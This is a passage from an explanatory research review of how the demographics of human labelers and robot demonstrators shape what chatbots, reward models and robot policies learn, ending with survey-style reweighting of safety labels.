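Ali and colleagues found no sign that a group difference in one trait carried over to the other. Copies of the model trained on women's toxicity ratings were about as emotionally aware as those trained on men's, and training on liberals' rather than conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness made no clear difference to toxicity. The same was true for White and Black participants' ratings.

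### Why higher ratings produced lower scores

Black and conservative participants rated the chatbot's answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their feedback scored lower on that trait. Both results can hold because preference training depends on which answer a group rates above another, not on how high the group's ratings are overall.

Suppose that raters simply say whether each answer is emotionally aware, and that a warm answer gets a yes with probability $p_w$ and a cool one with probability $p_c$. Take one rating of each answer and ignore ties. The odds that the warm answer comes out ahead are

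$$\frac{p_w(1-p_c)}{p_c(1-p_w)} = \frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_c/(1-p_c)} .$$

If a second group's odds of saying yes are 1.44 times as high for every answer, that factor multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction on the right and cancels. The model therefore receives the same preferences, even though the second group gives higher ratings.

The multilevel model of the ratings estimated this kind of shift, which applies equally to all answers. The language models must therefore have learned from something else, such as a difference in which answers the groups ranked higher or how sharply they separated them. For example, suppose group A says yes to 80% of warm answers and 60% of cool ones, while group B says yes to 60% and 20%. Group A's ratings are higher overall, but the warm answer wins 73% of group A's untied comparisons and 86% of group B's, so group B's feedback trains the model more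 strongly toward warmth.

This example shows that the two results are compatible, but it may not describe what happened. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.15, so the two traits are linked. If White and liberal participants had simply given a stronger push toward emotionally aware answers, their models should probably have been less toxic too, but Ali and colleagues found no such difference between the groups' models.

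Alternatively, the groups may have had different standards for emotional awareness, and GPT-4o-mini's standard may have been closer to that of the White and liberal participants. Comparing how the groups ranked the same pairs of answers would help decide between these explanations.

### How far the comparison isolates the group

Ali and colleagues showed each participant five answers chosen at random from the same collection of 1,761. The 138 Black participants could therefore supply at most 690 ratings for each trait. If an equal number of White participants' ratings were spread the same way, only about a third of the answers rated by one group would also have a rating from the other. The overlap is much greater for men and women, with about 2,500 ratings each.

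Random assignment keeps one group from systematically getting worse answers, but chance differences remain, especially between small groups. Few people can have rated two answers to the same prompt, so most training comparisons probably combine one person's rating of the preferred answer with someone else's rating of the rejected one. Some comparisons would then reflect how strictly the two people rate more than any difference between the answers. Having each person compare two answers directly would remove this noise.

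Groups split by one trait can also differ in others. Most of the German participants were probably White, so the White group's feedback would contain more judgments of translated text than the Black group's. Statistical adjustment can separate the effects of country and ethnicity on the ratings, but a model trained on one group's feedback is affected by all the traits that shaped that feedback. The risk seems modest here, because country made no clear difference to ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness. In general, researchers should match the groups on country, age, education and politics before training on their feedback.

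People within each group often disagreed about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Ali and colleagues don't report alpha for emotional awareness, which they used in two of their three comparisons.

An alpha this low doesn't rule out a real difference between the groups' averages, but a different sample of 138 people might have produced a noticeably different model. The pooled results' margins of error indicate how much the result might change with another model, but not with other participants, because all seven models learned from the same people. The paper reports no random splits within a group, which would have helped to measure the effect of recruiting other people.

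Using seven models did help with another source of chance, the random variation in how each model's training turns out. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen3-14B scored 2.6 points higher after training on White participants' feedback than after training on Black participants' feedback. For the smaller WizardVicuna-3B, the gap was 2.9 points in the other direction. Across all seven models these gaps nearly cancel, as they should if they are random. A five-point gap in emotional awareness would be weak evidence if it came from one model, but it is more credible as an average over seven.

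### Whose norm the judge applies

Ali and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's ratings against two human experts' ratings of 50 answers and found 85% agreement. The 15% disagreement is about three times as large as the gaps in emotional awareness between the trained models. If GPT-4o-mini made mistakes at random and equally often for both models, the mistakes would shrink a gap but wouldn't create one. If its mistakes favored one group's idea of emotional awareness, its ratings could show a gap between two models that each satisfied their own raters equally well.

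Other evidence suggests that a different judge might have favored a different group's feedback. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compares language models' content moderation judgments with those of ten demographic groups of human annotators. In one of its tests, the groups whose judgments were closest to a model's varied from model to model.

Telling a judge which group to consider may not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave language models prompts and a description of a person's gender, age, education and ethnicity, and asked how safe each prompt was. The ratings from GPT-4o, a larger relative of GPT-4o-mini, varied little with the description. Naseem and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that GPT-4o applies one norm whatever group it is told about. They collected no human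 ratings of the prompts, so their results can't show whose norm that would be.

A better check would have both groups of participants rate answers from both trained models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. If each group gave higher ratings to the model trained on its own feedback, training would have passed on each group's idea of emotional awareness. If everyone preferred the model trained on White participants' feedback, that feedback would have trained the model better. GPT-4o-mini's judgments alone can't distinguish these two cases.

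### Inferring labelers from a model's opinions

Before experiments like this, researchers looked for traces of labelers in finished models. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine OpenAI and AI21 Labs models 1,498 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. They compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Their score for how well two sets of answers match is

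$$\mathcal{A}(D_1,D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{\mathcal{W}\big(D_1(q),D_2(q)\big)}{N_q-1}\right).$$

$Q$ is the set of questions, $D_1(q)$ and $D_2(q)$ are the two distributions of answers to question $q$, and $N_q$ is the number of options. $\mathcal{W}$, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance answers must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale and a model always picks the option next to it, the score is $1 - 1/3$, or 0.67. If the model always picks the opposite end of the scale, the score is 0.

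Models trained only to predict internet text most closely resembled people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback more closely resembled liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. The text-only model davinci had a similarity score of 0.801 for people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for those earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708.

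Both scores fell, so the later model moved away from wealthy people too, though less than it did from the poor. One reason both fell is that the model typically put over 99% of its probability on a single option, while people in any group give a mixture of answers.

Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to the feedback-trained models resembled the young, educated labelers in the InstructGPT survey. That survey included almost nobody over 65, a group whose opinions all nine models matched poorly. But the researchers warned that they couldn't attribute these patterns to the labelers, because OpenAI had not disclosed the data or the labelers behind its commercial models. The InstructGPT survey also has no figures for politics, income or religion, so any resemblance on those traits can't be checked. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the models trained only on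 text.

Newer OpenAI models can show a similar lean. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans on a similar measure. When researchers trained versions of the model on left-leaning material about either the economy or music, its answers about gun policy also shifted substantially. A model's opinion about guns may therefore come from training data that never mentioned them, so inferring a cause from a lean can be misleading.

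Not all models trained on preferences lean toward educated liberals. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven open reward models. On the American survey questions, their scores best matched people from the South with less formal education. The models ranked most groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, but their rankings by education were less similar (0.42).

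How closely the scores matched people's opinions depended more on the model than on the group. On a dataset of conversations with AI systems, the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 for the reward model from Safe RLHF to 0.930 for one from the OpenAssistant project. Some of that range may come from the method, because Elle converted reward scores into probabilities. A model with widely spread scores gets more uneven probabilities than one with scores close together, even if both rank the answers identically.

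### What the model brings from its earlier training

A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a large amount of text, and some of its preferences come from that earlier training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma on the same preference data with the same settings. They had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma versions ranked words about relationships higher. The language models already differed in this way before they were trained on preferences.

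The gap narrowed early in training and then leveled off. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to close most of it. Even then, a third model family, Qwen, remained different from the other two. Two reward models that another team trained in a different way still differed after more than 630,000 comparisons.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides evidence that both the starting model and the feedback affect which answers a reward model favors. Reward models slightly favored answers written by the language model they were built from, whatever preference data they were trained on. Those trained on data from the Tulu project also favored Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on other data did.

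Because Ali and colleagues compared copies of the same model, its earlier training can't explain why the copies differ. That training could still affect the size of the difference, since a model that already has strong tendencies may change less when trained on a few thousand ratings. Commercial models have no such copies for comparison, so a tendency in their answers could have come from either the earlier training or the ratings.

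The example answers that developers use before preference training may matter even more. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama and Qwen models through both stages, asking them 550 questions at regular intervals about topics such as abortion and immigration. Another language model classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

The example answers quickly set the models' positions, though nobody had designed the datasets to teach political views. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, made it more supportive of immigration.

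Preference training then changed little. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets, including the choices that Anthropic's workers made in 2022, and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar positions and differed mostly in features such as length and tone. A labeler with strong views on immigration can't express them by choosing between two answers with the same position on it.

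To test this explanation, the researchers created 9,453 prompts with one answer on each side of an issue. Direct preference optimization now shifted the models substantially. Training them to prefer the supportive answers on immigration raised the probability of support by 0.53. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, barely changed that probability because it penalizes drifting from the starting model.

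Ali and colleagues' raters had unusually clear differences to choose between, because some of the chatbot's answers came from instructions to be empathetic and others from instructions to defend patriarchy. The study also compared groups using only direct preference optimization. In a separate test on the same feedback, that method lowered toxicity by 0.159, while a reinforcement learning method called GRPO lowered it by 0.020. A developer who used GRPO, or who collected choices between very similar answers, would probably see smaller differences between groups than Ali and colleagues did.

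### Separating labelers from text and policy

To estimate how much labelers influence the trained model, researchers could vary the starting model, the group of labelers and the written instructions independently. Two starting models, two groups and two sets of instructions make eight combinations. The difference between groups, averaged over the other two factors, estimates the labelers' influence. Repeating the experiment with different people from each group would show how much the result depends on the individuals chosen.

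The combinations can also show when the choice of labelers matters. Suppose feedback from two groups produces models whose toxicity scores differ by 0.05 when the instructions leave "toxic" undefined, but by 0.01 when they define it in detail. Then most of the gap came from decisions that the vague instructions left to the labelers. If the gap stays at 0.05 with the detailed instructions, the groups either interpret them differently or don't follow them.

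Ideally, the same people would label under both sets of instructions, with a randomly chosen half starting with each set. Otherwise the instructions and the pool of labelers could change together, as can easily happen when a company revises its policy and hires new contractors in the same month. It would also help to train one copy of the model on randomly shuffled preferences. Those labels don't reflect anyone's opinion, so any change in that copy comes from exposure to the answers or from training itself.

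Researchers have to decide how much the groups' answers should differ. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses only survey questions on which two groups' majority answers differ: 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. This makes an effect easier to detect, but it can't show how large the effect would be in ordinary training data, where most questions aren't contested. Running the experiment on both kinds of data would show how much the effect differs between them.

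Researchers can check their method by planting a known bias and testing whether the experiment detects it. *BA-DPO* (2026) does this with simulated biases among annotators. If an experiment can't detect a planted bias, its failure to find a difference between real groups means little. The paper also notes a shortage of real data, with no known public preference dataset that both identifies individual annotators and includes answers with features linked to gender or race.

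Outsiders can run these experiments on open models, but not on the commercial systems that most people use. A company could run them on its own model by saving a copy just before preference training and retraining duplicates of it on different labelers' choices, provided it had recorded who made each choice.

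## Robot demonstrations: who performs them and which habits the robot keeps

Researchers have trained copies of one chatbot on feedback from different groups of people. No published study appears to have done the same for robots, with demonstrators of different ages or cultures. Researchers have, however, measured how individual operators move and how much of that movement the robot keeps after training. Those results can't establish that groups teach different limits, but they show what a fair comparison of groups would have to control for.

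### Researchers as demonstrators

In the best-known academic datasets, the demonstrators are mostly people who work in robotics laboratories. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) describes 76,000 successful demonstrations that teleoperators recorded over 12 months at 13 institutions in North America, Asia and Europe, all with the same kind of robot arm. The paper reports 50 operators, but its list of contributors names 52, all of them co-authors. Although the recordings come from three continents, the contributors' affiliations show that 47 of the 52 worked at American institutions. Two of the others worked in Montreal, two in South Korea and one in Edinburgh.

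Each DROID recording includes video from three cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and gripper, written instructions, the name of the building and an ID for the operator. The listed features don't include the operator's age, sex, handedness or country of birth. Researchers can use the ID to group recordings by person, and they could still ask the 52 operators for the missing details. But nearly all of the operators were robotics researchers or students, so their answers wouldn't be much use for comparing cultures.

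Operators chose the rooms and listed the tasks possible in each. Software then picked a task from the list at random, which kept operators from favoring the easy ones. Operators decided the route, speed and grip themselves, because the software didn't specify how to do the task.

These choices still affect new robots. *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents a family of robot models, uses 74,604 DROID recordings as training data, after removing the parts where the robot was idle.

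Walke, Black and colleagues (2023) relied on even fewer people for *BridgeData V2*. They collected all 50,365 human demonstrations at one institution, and they thank six people for collecting data but don't describe them further. If those six recorded all the demonstrations, they averaged more than 8,000 each. One of the six also appears among DROID's operators. Most of the recordings come from seven toy kitchens. This matters for the limits a robot learns, because a toy stove can't burn anything and a demonstrator has little reason to move as carefully as they would around a real one.

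Pooling datasets doesn't necessarily fix this. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. Its analysis of the collection's diversity counts robots, scenes, skills and objects but not people, so a user can't look up, for example, how many operators were over 50.

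### Paid operators and filmed workers

Companies now collect far more demonstration data than universities do. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer team (2026) at the Chinese robot company AgiBot drew on records of 207,030 hours of collection, about a century of full-time work for one person and almost 600 times DROID's 350 hours. The team distinguishes its operators by experience, which matters a great deal, but gives no breakdown by age, sex or region. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026), a report for the news site Rest of World, describes Chinese technology companies as mobilizing large numbers of people for this work.

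Many demonstrators wear a camera while doing their usual work and never touch a robot. The footage, called *egocentric video*, shows the work from roughly the worker's own point of view. India has become an important source. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a 40-year-old woman packing aprons with a GoPro on her head at a textile factory in the southern city of Karur. It was the third time someone had told her to wear one. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage was meant to train robots. She earns $90 a month, working six days a week.

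Other workers know they are training robots and are paid for it. *From chopping vegetables to folding clothes, Indian workers are teaching AI-powered robots* (Devadasan, 2026), a Gulf News article with video from the news agency AFP, describes a 25-year-old in Chennai who earns about 250 rupees ($3) an hour filming her chores for the data company Objectways. The packer's wage comes to roughly 40 cents an hour, and NPR mentions no extra payment for the footage.

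Consent also affects what anyone can learn about the demonstrators. A worker who doesn't know why she is being recorded can't refuse to take part. She also can't usefully answer questions about her training or explain that she folds aprons a certain way because a supervisor insists on it. The camera records only the folding, so a developer in another country can't tell a factory rule from a personal habit.

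Objectways also has people film themselves using hand-held robot claws. One man in its Karur offices screwed bottle lids on and off, a job the company repeats about 100 times with bottles of different sizes and materials. If the same few young men do all the repetitions, the later recordings cover more kinds of bottles but add little information about how other people would open them.

### How much of a detour survives training

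The most direct evidence on which habits a robot keeps comes from the Maniformer team. They trained four versions of π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, to move a block with the right arm and then again with the left. Each version was trained on 100 demonstrations, and the team replaced none, 20%, 50% or 80% of the clean ones with demonstrations that contained pauses and detours. The replacements had wrist paths about a third longer than the clean demonstrations and 1.8 times as much *jerk*, a measure of how abruptly acceleration changes.

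| Share with detours | Wrist path, people | Wrist path, robot | Jerk, people | Jerk, robot | Robot's time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 3.29 | 3.23 | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 3.82 | 3.28 | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 4.73 | 3.98 | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 5.46 | 4.21 | 32.6 s |

To calculate how much of a habit the robot kept, divide the change in its behavior by the change in the demonstrations. Between the first and last rows this gives

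$$\frac{1.13-0.94}{1.04-0.83} \approx 0.90 \quad\text{for path length and}\quad \frac{4.21-3.23}{5.46-3.29} \approx 0.45 \quad\text{for jerk.}$$

The robot smoothed out more than half of the added roughness but kept about 90% of the added distance. Checking whether it completed the task wouldn't necessarily reveal the extra distance, because a robot can take a long route and still put the block in the right place.

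The robot's path also got steadily longer as the share of detours rose. In that respect, direct imitation is closer to training a cost model than to inferring prohibitions from what demonstrators never do. Developers who use direct imitation need to know how much of the data each person or group contributed, not just whether they contributed.

Maniformer attributes the detours to the equipment. Operators overshoot when the video lags behind the robot, and they take roundabout routes when a joint reaches its limit. The experiment didn't compare operators with each other, and it used only one task and one model, so the 90% figure may not apply to other habits.

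Pauses are harder to predict. The number of brief slowdowns in the robot's movements didn't rise consistently with the share of detours. But in the BridgeData V2 experiments, Walke and colleagues noticed that three of their six training methods produced more pauses than the others. They attributed this to those methods being flexible enough to reproduce the pauses in the demonstrations. Whether a robot picks up an operator's hesitation could therefore depend on how it is trained.

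### Actions without their reasons

A robot can copy an action without learning when it is appropriate. The Maniformer team tested this with a block placed outside the robot's initial field of view, which the robot had to pick up with whichever hand was nearer. In some demonstrations, the operator stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it directly. Robots trained on these chose the correct hand 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The figure was 53% when operators saw only what the robot's camera saw but already knew where the block was, and 100% when they first made the robot lean over and look.

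The successful robots learned from recordings that showed the reason for a choice before the choice was made. This matters for safety habits because caution often depends on something a camera doesn't pick up. A cook who knows a pan has just come out of the oven will avoid its handle. If nothing in the recording shows that the pan is hot, a robot could learn to avoid every pan handle or treat the cook's avoidance as random variation. Adding cooks from other cultures wouldn't help if the recordings still didn't show which pans were hot.

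### Skill can look like a group difference

Operators change a great deal with practice. Six operators in the Maniformer study collected data continuously for 5 to 7 weeks. They started at about 180 to 400 successful items per hour and ended at 790 to 1,030, an improvement of 2 to 4.5 times. Novices tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators moved several at once. A study that compared newly hired 60-year-olds with 25-year-olds with two months' experience would therefore mostly measure the effect of practice, not age.

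Researchers have known for some time that a demonstrator's skill affects the trained robot. In *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, the study behind the robomimic software, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) recorded six teleoperators controlling simulated robots. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). Each pair supplied 100 demonstrations per task. The researchers trained robots to put a can in a bin or a square nut on a rod, using two algorithms, one that used only information from the current moment and one that also used information from earlier moments.

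| Task and algorithm | Worse pair | Okay pair | Better pair | Worse and better pairs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, without memory | 56.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Can, with memory | 92.0% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Nut, without memory | 22.0% | 27.3% | 58.7% | 46.7% |
| Nut, with memory | 39.3% | 45.3% | 66.0% | 73.3% |

The percentages are the robots' success rates. Memory nearly closed the gap between operators on the can task but not on the nut task, which requires more precision. Adding the worse pair's demonstrations to those of the better pair lowered the success rate of robots without memory but slightly raised that of robots with memory, at least partly because the combined set was twice as large. With the same memory-based algorithm, 200 demonstrations of the nut task from one experienced operator still produced a better robot (84%) than 300 from all six people (78%).

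Each category has only two people, so the differences may come from those individuals as much as from their experience. The study also measured only whether the robot finished the task, not whether it handled the can gently or kept away from other objects.

A skilled person's technique can also be wrong for a robot. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head, where it can easily slip from the robot's grasp. The paper notes that even experts struggle to spot such demonstrations, because strategies differ gradually in angle, contact point and force.

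### Working zones, posture and age

Operators with the same instructions and equipment still develop individual habits. In *TRIP-Bag*, Myers, Yamsani and colleagues (2026) built a pair of robot arms that fits in a suitcase, with two smaller arms that the operator moves to control them. Ten people who had never controlled a robot this way watched a three-minute video and then tried each of two tasks ten times. One task was to crack a toy egg by pulling its halves apart. When the researchers plotted where the robot's hands met, they found that each person worked in a distinct area.

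Some of this may come from posture. The researchers also plotted one person's recordings from several locations and found that the working zone moved, which they attribute mainly to differences in the height and placement of the equipment. Average height differs between men and women and between countries, so a group's demonstrations could have a different working zone because its members are taller. A developer might mistake that for a cultural idea of where it is safe to work. Myers and colleagues trained robots on the combined data and didn't test whether a robot would keep one person's zone.

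Age seems to affect how people control a robot, though the evidence comes from assistive robots rather than from demonstrations. In *Cyber Human Interaction*, Rupp and Behal (2022) review research on wheelchair-mounted robot arms that help people with disabilities reach and hold things. In one comparison, older adults took longer than younger adults and made fewer moves per minute, but the total number of moves didn't differ significantly. Rupp and Behal interpret this as caution, with the older adults thinking longer and arriving at an equally efficient plan.

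Caution is a plausible explanation, but the older group also scored lower on working memory, spatial ability and dexterity. Needing more time to find the right button would produce the same pattern as being careful. Women also took longer than men, but they did so by making more moves at a similar rate. The review suggests that men may have planned the whole route in advance while women planned one stage at a time.

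These studies didn't involve teaching a robot, so they don't show whether a robot trained by older adults would be slower or more careful. It might not be, because developers often remove slowness from the data. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Siemens that scores each demonstration and tells the operator what to improve. The score goes down for jerky movements, repeated opening and closing of the gripper, commands near the limits of the robot's range and time spent standing still. The researchers set the thresholds for each task from expert demonstrations.

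Novices often complete a task with repeated corrections that nobody would want a robot to copy, which is a good reason to encourage them to move more like experts. In a pilot study with three novices, the one who received automatic feedback improved faster than the other two, but since only one person received it, the difference could be individual talent. An older operator who stops to plan would probably get a lower score for standing still, and the feedback would encourage her to move more like the experts. The filter that *MolmoAct2* applied to DROID also removes idle stretches, whether the operator was distracted or thinking.

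Like the tests that screen labelers by their agreement with researchers, these filters can remove the differences that a more varied pool was supposed to add. The Maniformer team recommends judging demonstrations by their path length, continuity and duration, but also keeping any movement with a purpose, such as looking for an object or avoiding an obstacle. Somebody then has to decide whether a detour had a purpose, which often only the operator knows.

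### Steel plates and ceramic plates

An Objectways employee gave NPR an example of how local custom could affect the force a robot uses. Many people in India eat from stainless steel plates, which a robot could learn to grip hard, or even drop, without damage. The same force could break the ceramic plates many Americans use. This is an illustration from someone in the business, not an experimental result, but the mechanics are simple.

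Suppose a robot holds a plate upright between two fingertips, each pressing with force $F$. Friction has to support the plate's weight, so

$$2\mu F \ge mg, \qquad\text{or}\qquad F \ge \frac{mg}{2\mu},$$

where $m$ is the plate's mass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ measures how well the fingertips grip the surface. For a half-kilogram plate and $\mu = 0.25$, the minimum is about 10 newtons. A ceramic plate also has a maximum, the force at which it breaks. Steel plates have no maximum in the range that people use, so a demonstrator who presses with 40 newtons hasn't done anything wrong. Recordings of steel plates therefore contain information about the minimum force and none about the maximum, however many people make them.

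In this example the limit depends on the plate, not the person, so an Indian worker handling ceramic plates could teach the robot the right limit, and an American handling steel ones couldn't. Objectways has a mock three-bedroom house in its offices in Karur, and it could presumably buy ceramic plates for the kitchen. It also pays Americans to film themselves doing housework, because most of the clients who want first-person recordings of chores are in the United States. Those recordings suit the clients, but they combine American plates, kitchens and people, so nobody can tell from them which of the three matters.

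Video also doesn't measure how hard a hand is pressing. Teleoperation systems can record force, but the force may depend more on the control software than on the operator. In the Maniformer study, experienced operators opened a door with a robot arm in two modes. In representative trials, the force peaked at 120.5 newtons when the arm followed commands rigidly and at 34.6 newtons when it yielded to resistance. If Indian operators used one mode and American operators the other, their robots might learn very different force limits for reasons unrelated to custom.

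### An experiment on groups of demonstrators

The closest research is on how people perceive robots. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) examines whether people's reactions to a robot's movements vary with age, sex, and location or culture. Its hypotheses were that younger people would prefer smoother movements and that culture would make no difference. Even a clear result would apply to people watching a robot, who may want something different from what they would demonstrate themselves.

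*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of people whom robot datasets usually leave out. It will recruit people with no background in robotics or computer science who look after older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbors. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms household tasks in a real house at Georgia Tech. They will make up to three visits and choose the tasks themselves on the last one. The researchers intend to publish the recordings with information about each participant.

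The planned comparison is between people trained before they start and people who only receive feedback along the way, so it won't test whether nurses and relatives teach different limits. The published data might allow a first look at that question if they include enough nurses and relatives. The participants also all provide care, and the people who receive it might want the robot to behave differently.

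A controlled experiment could compare, for example, adults under 35 with adults over 65, or people who grew up in India with people who grew up in the United States. Everyone would use the same kind of robot with the same control mode and video delay, at a height adjusted to their body. They would practice until both groups reached the same speed and success rate on a neutral task. DROID's 13 institutions have shown that laboratories on different continents can use matching equipment. The laboratories would also have to calibrate the robots carefully, since a robot with miscalibrated joints failed all 30 trials in one of the Maniformer team's tests.

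The tasks need a real choice between a quick way and a cautious one. An operator might reach past a full glass near the edge of a table, carry a pot of water over or around an open laptop, and stack plates. Each group should stack both steel and ceramic plates, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the person from that of the object. Afterward, they should ask each operator whether an unused route was forbidden, risky or just inconvenient, because the recordings alone don't show why it went unused.

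The researchers would then train copies of one model on equal amounts of data from each group and, as in the test for chatbots, on random halves of a single group. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the groups' average distances from the glass, and $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the distances kept by the robots they trained, the share of the difference that carries over is

$$T = \frac{R_A - R_B}{D_A - D_B}.$$

For instance, suppose group A stays 12 cm from the glass and group B stays 8 cm, while their robots stay 11.4 cm and 9 cm away. The robots differ by 2.4 cm and the groups by 4 cm, so $T$ is $2.4/4$, or 0.6. The ratio is useful only if the groups' own distances clearly differ, since dividing by a difference close to zero gives a meaningless result. The researchers should also run a constraint-inference algorithm on each group's recordings to see whether it infers different prohibitions, such as never moving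 a pot over a laptop.

If the groups handle the objects alike, the makeup of the pool doesn't matter for these tasks. If they differ only when one group uses steel plates and the other ceramic, the developer needs more varied objects. If they handle identical objects differently, but their robots differ no more than robots trained on random halves of the pool, there is no sign that training preserved the habit. There would be good evidence that demographic groups teach robots different constraints only if the robots differed by more than that when the objects were identical, and the operators explained the difference as a matter of what one shouldn't do.

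The main expense would be people. If each group had 78 people, as in the calculation for labelers, and each person recorded three tasks ten times, the two groups would produce 4,680 demonstrations, about 6% of the number in DROID. Detecting small differences in caution could require more people. Practice could take weeks with a complicated control system, but probably much less with a simple one. All ten novices in Myers and colleagues' study were able to pass toy fruit from one robot arm to the other and put it in a basket within ten attempts.

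## Correcting the pool by reweighting the labels already collected

Survey researchers rarely get a sample that matches the population, so they routinely give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups. Developers of AI systems could do the same with safety labels but typically don't, according to *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a short course for survey researchers. One reason is that each item usually has only about three labels. If 20% of a pool belongs to group B, about half of the items will have no label from group B ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$), and reweighting can't add group B's view to any of those items. It can still correct what a model learns from thousands of items, because the model can apply what it learned from group B's labels to similar items that group B didn't label.

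### Calculating the weights

The developer starts by choosing the target population, which is a decision about whose judgments should count. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool, which has groups in roughly the same proportions as the population, from a diverse one, which contains a wide range of people. Weights can make a pool more representative but not more diverse. A developer who wants to catch every harm that somebody might notice needs a diverse pool, and may not want the population's proportions, which would give a group that makes up 1% of the population only 1% of the influence.

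The developer then chooses which traits to weight by. A trait is useful only if it is related to both who joined the pool and how they label. If left-handed people are scarce in the pool but label like everyone else, weighting by handedness makes the results noisier without making them more accurate. Comparing how groups label the same items can show which traits matter, but demographics predict individual labels only weakly, so age, sex and education may miss much of what affects labeling. For each trait, the developer also needs population figures from a census or a good survey, and labelers' answers to the same questions.

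A group's post-stratification weight is its share of the target population, $P_g$, divided by its share of the pool, $S_g$:

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}.$$

In the earlier cost-model example, group A made up 80% of the pool and 40% of the target population, so its weight is 0.5. Group B made up 20% and 60%, so its weight is 3. If 30% of group A and 70% of group B flag an output, the weighted rate is

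$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 3 \times 0.7 = 0.54,$$

the same as the population's. The output passed at the pool's unweighted rate of 0.38 and now fails.

Reweighting works only if the people in the pool label as the rest of their group would. Sarig, Galili and Eilat's guide to Meta's survey-weighting software, *balance* (2023), describes a famous poll whose respondents were unusual. In 1936, the *Literary Digest* magazine polled about 2.4 million American voters and predicted that Alf Landon would defeat Franklin Roosevelt, who won easily. The magazine had relied on lists of its readers, telephone owners and club members, who were richer than most voters, and weighting by income might have helped correct for that. But only 24% of the people it contacted replied, and those who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to reply, which weighting by income wouldn't have corrected.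 Safety labeling may have a similar problem, because people who find violent or hateful text especially upsetting are probably less likely to take a job reading it, whatever their age or sex.

### Raking when only the totals are known

To weight by several traits at once, a developer must know the population share of every combination, such as women over 45 with a degree, and have enough labelers in each. Often the developer knows only the totals for each trait. *Raking*, also called iterative proportional fitting, needs only those totals. It adjusts the weights to match the population on the first trait, then the second, and so on. Each adjustment slightly disturbs the earlier matches, so the cycle repeats until the weights stop changing.

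Suppose a pool of 100 people is 60% male and 70% under 45, and the target population is evenly split on both traits. The table gives each group's percentage of the total weight.

| Stage | Men under 45 | Men 45 or older | Women under 45 | Women 45 or older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| After matching sex | 33.3 | 16.7 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| After matching age | 23.5 | 28.6 | 26.5 | 21.4 |
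| Final | 22.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 22.5 |

Matching age leaves women with only 47.9% of the weight, so the procedure has to correct for sex again. Dividing the last row by the first gives weights of about 0.56, 1.38, 0.92 and 2.25.

Raking corrects the totals for age and sex, but not necessarily their combinations. It preserves the pool's relationship between age and sex, so older men still outweigh older women, although most countries have more older women than older men. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against relying on raked weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup such as young adults.

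### Using the weights in training

Developers can apply the weights by copying labels or by changing the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A weighted loss is

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, \ell_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

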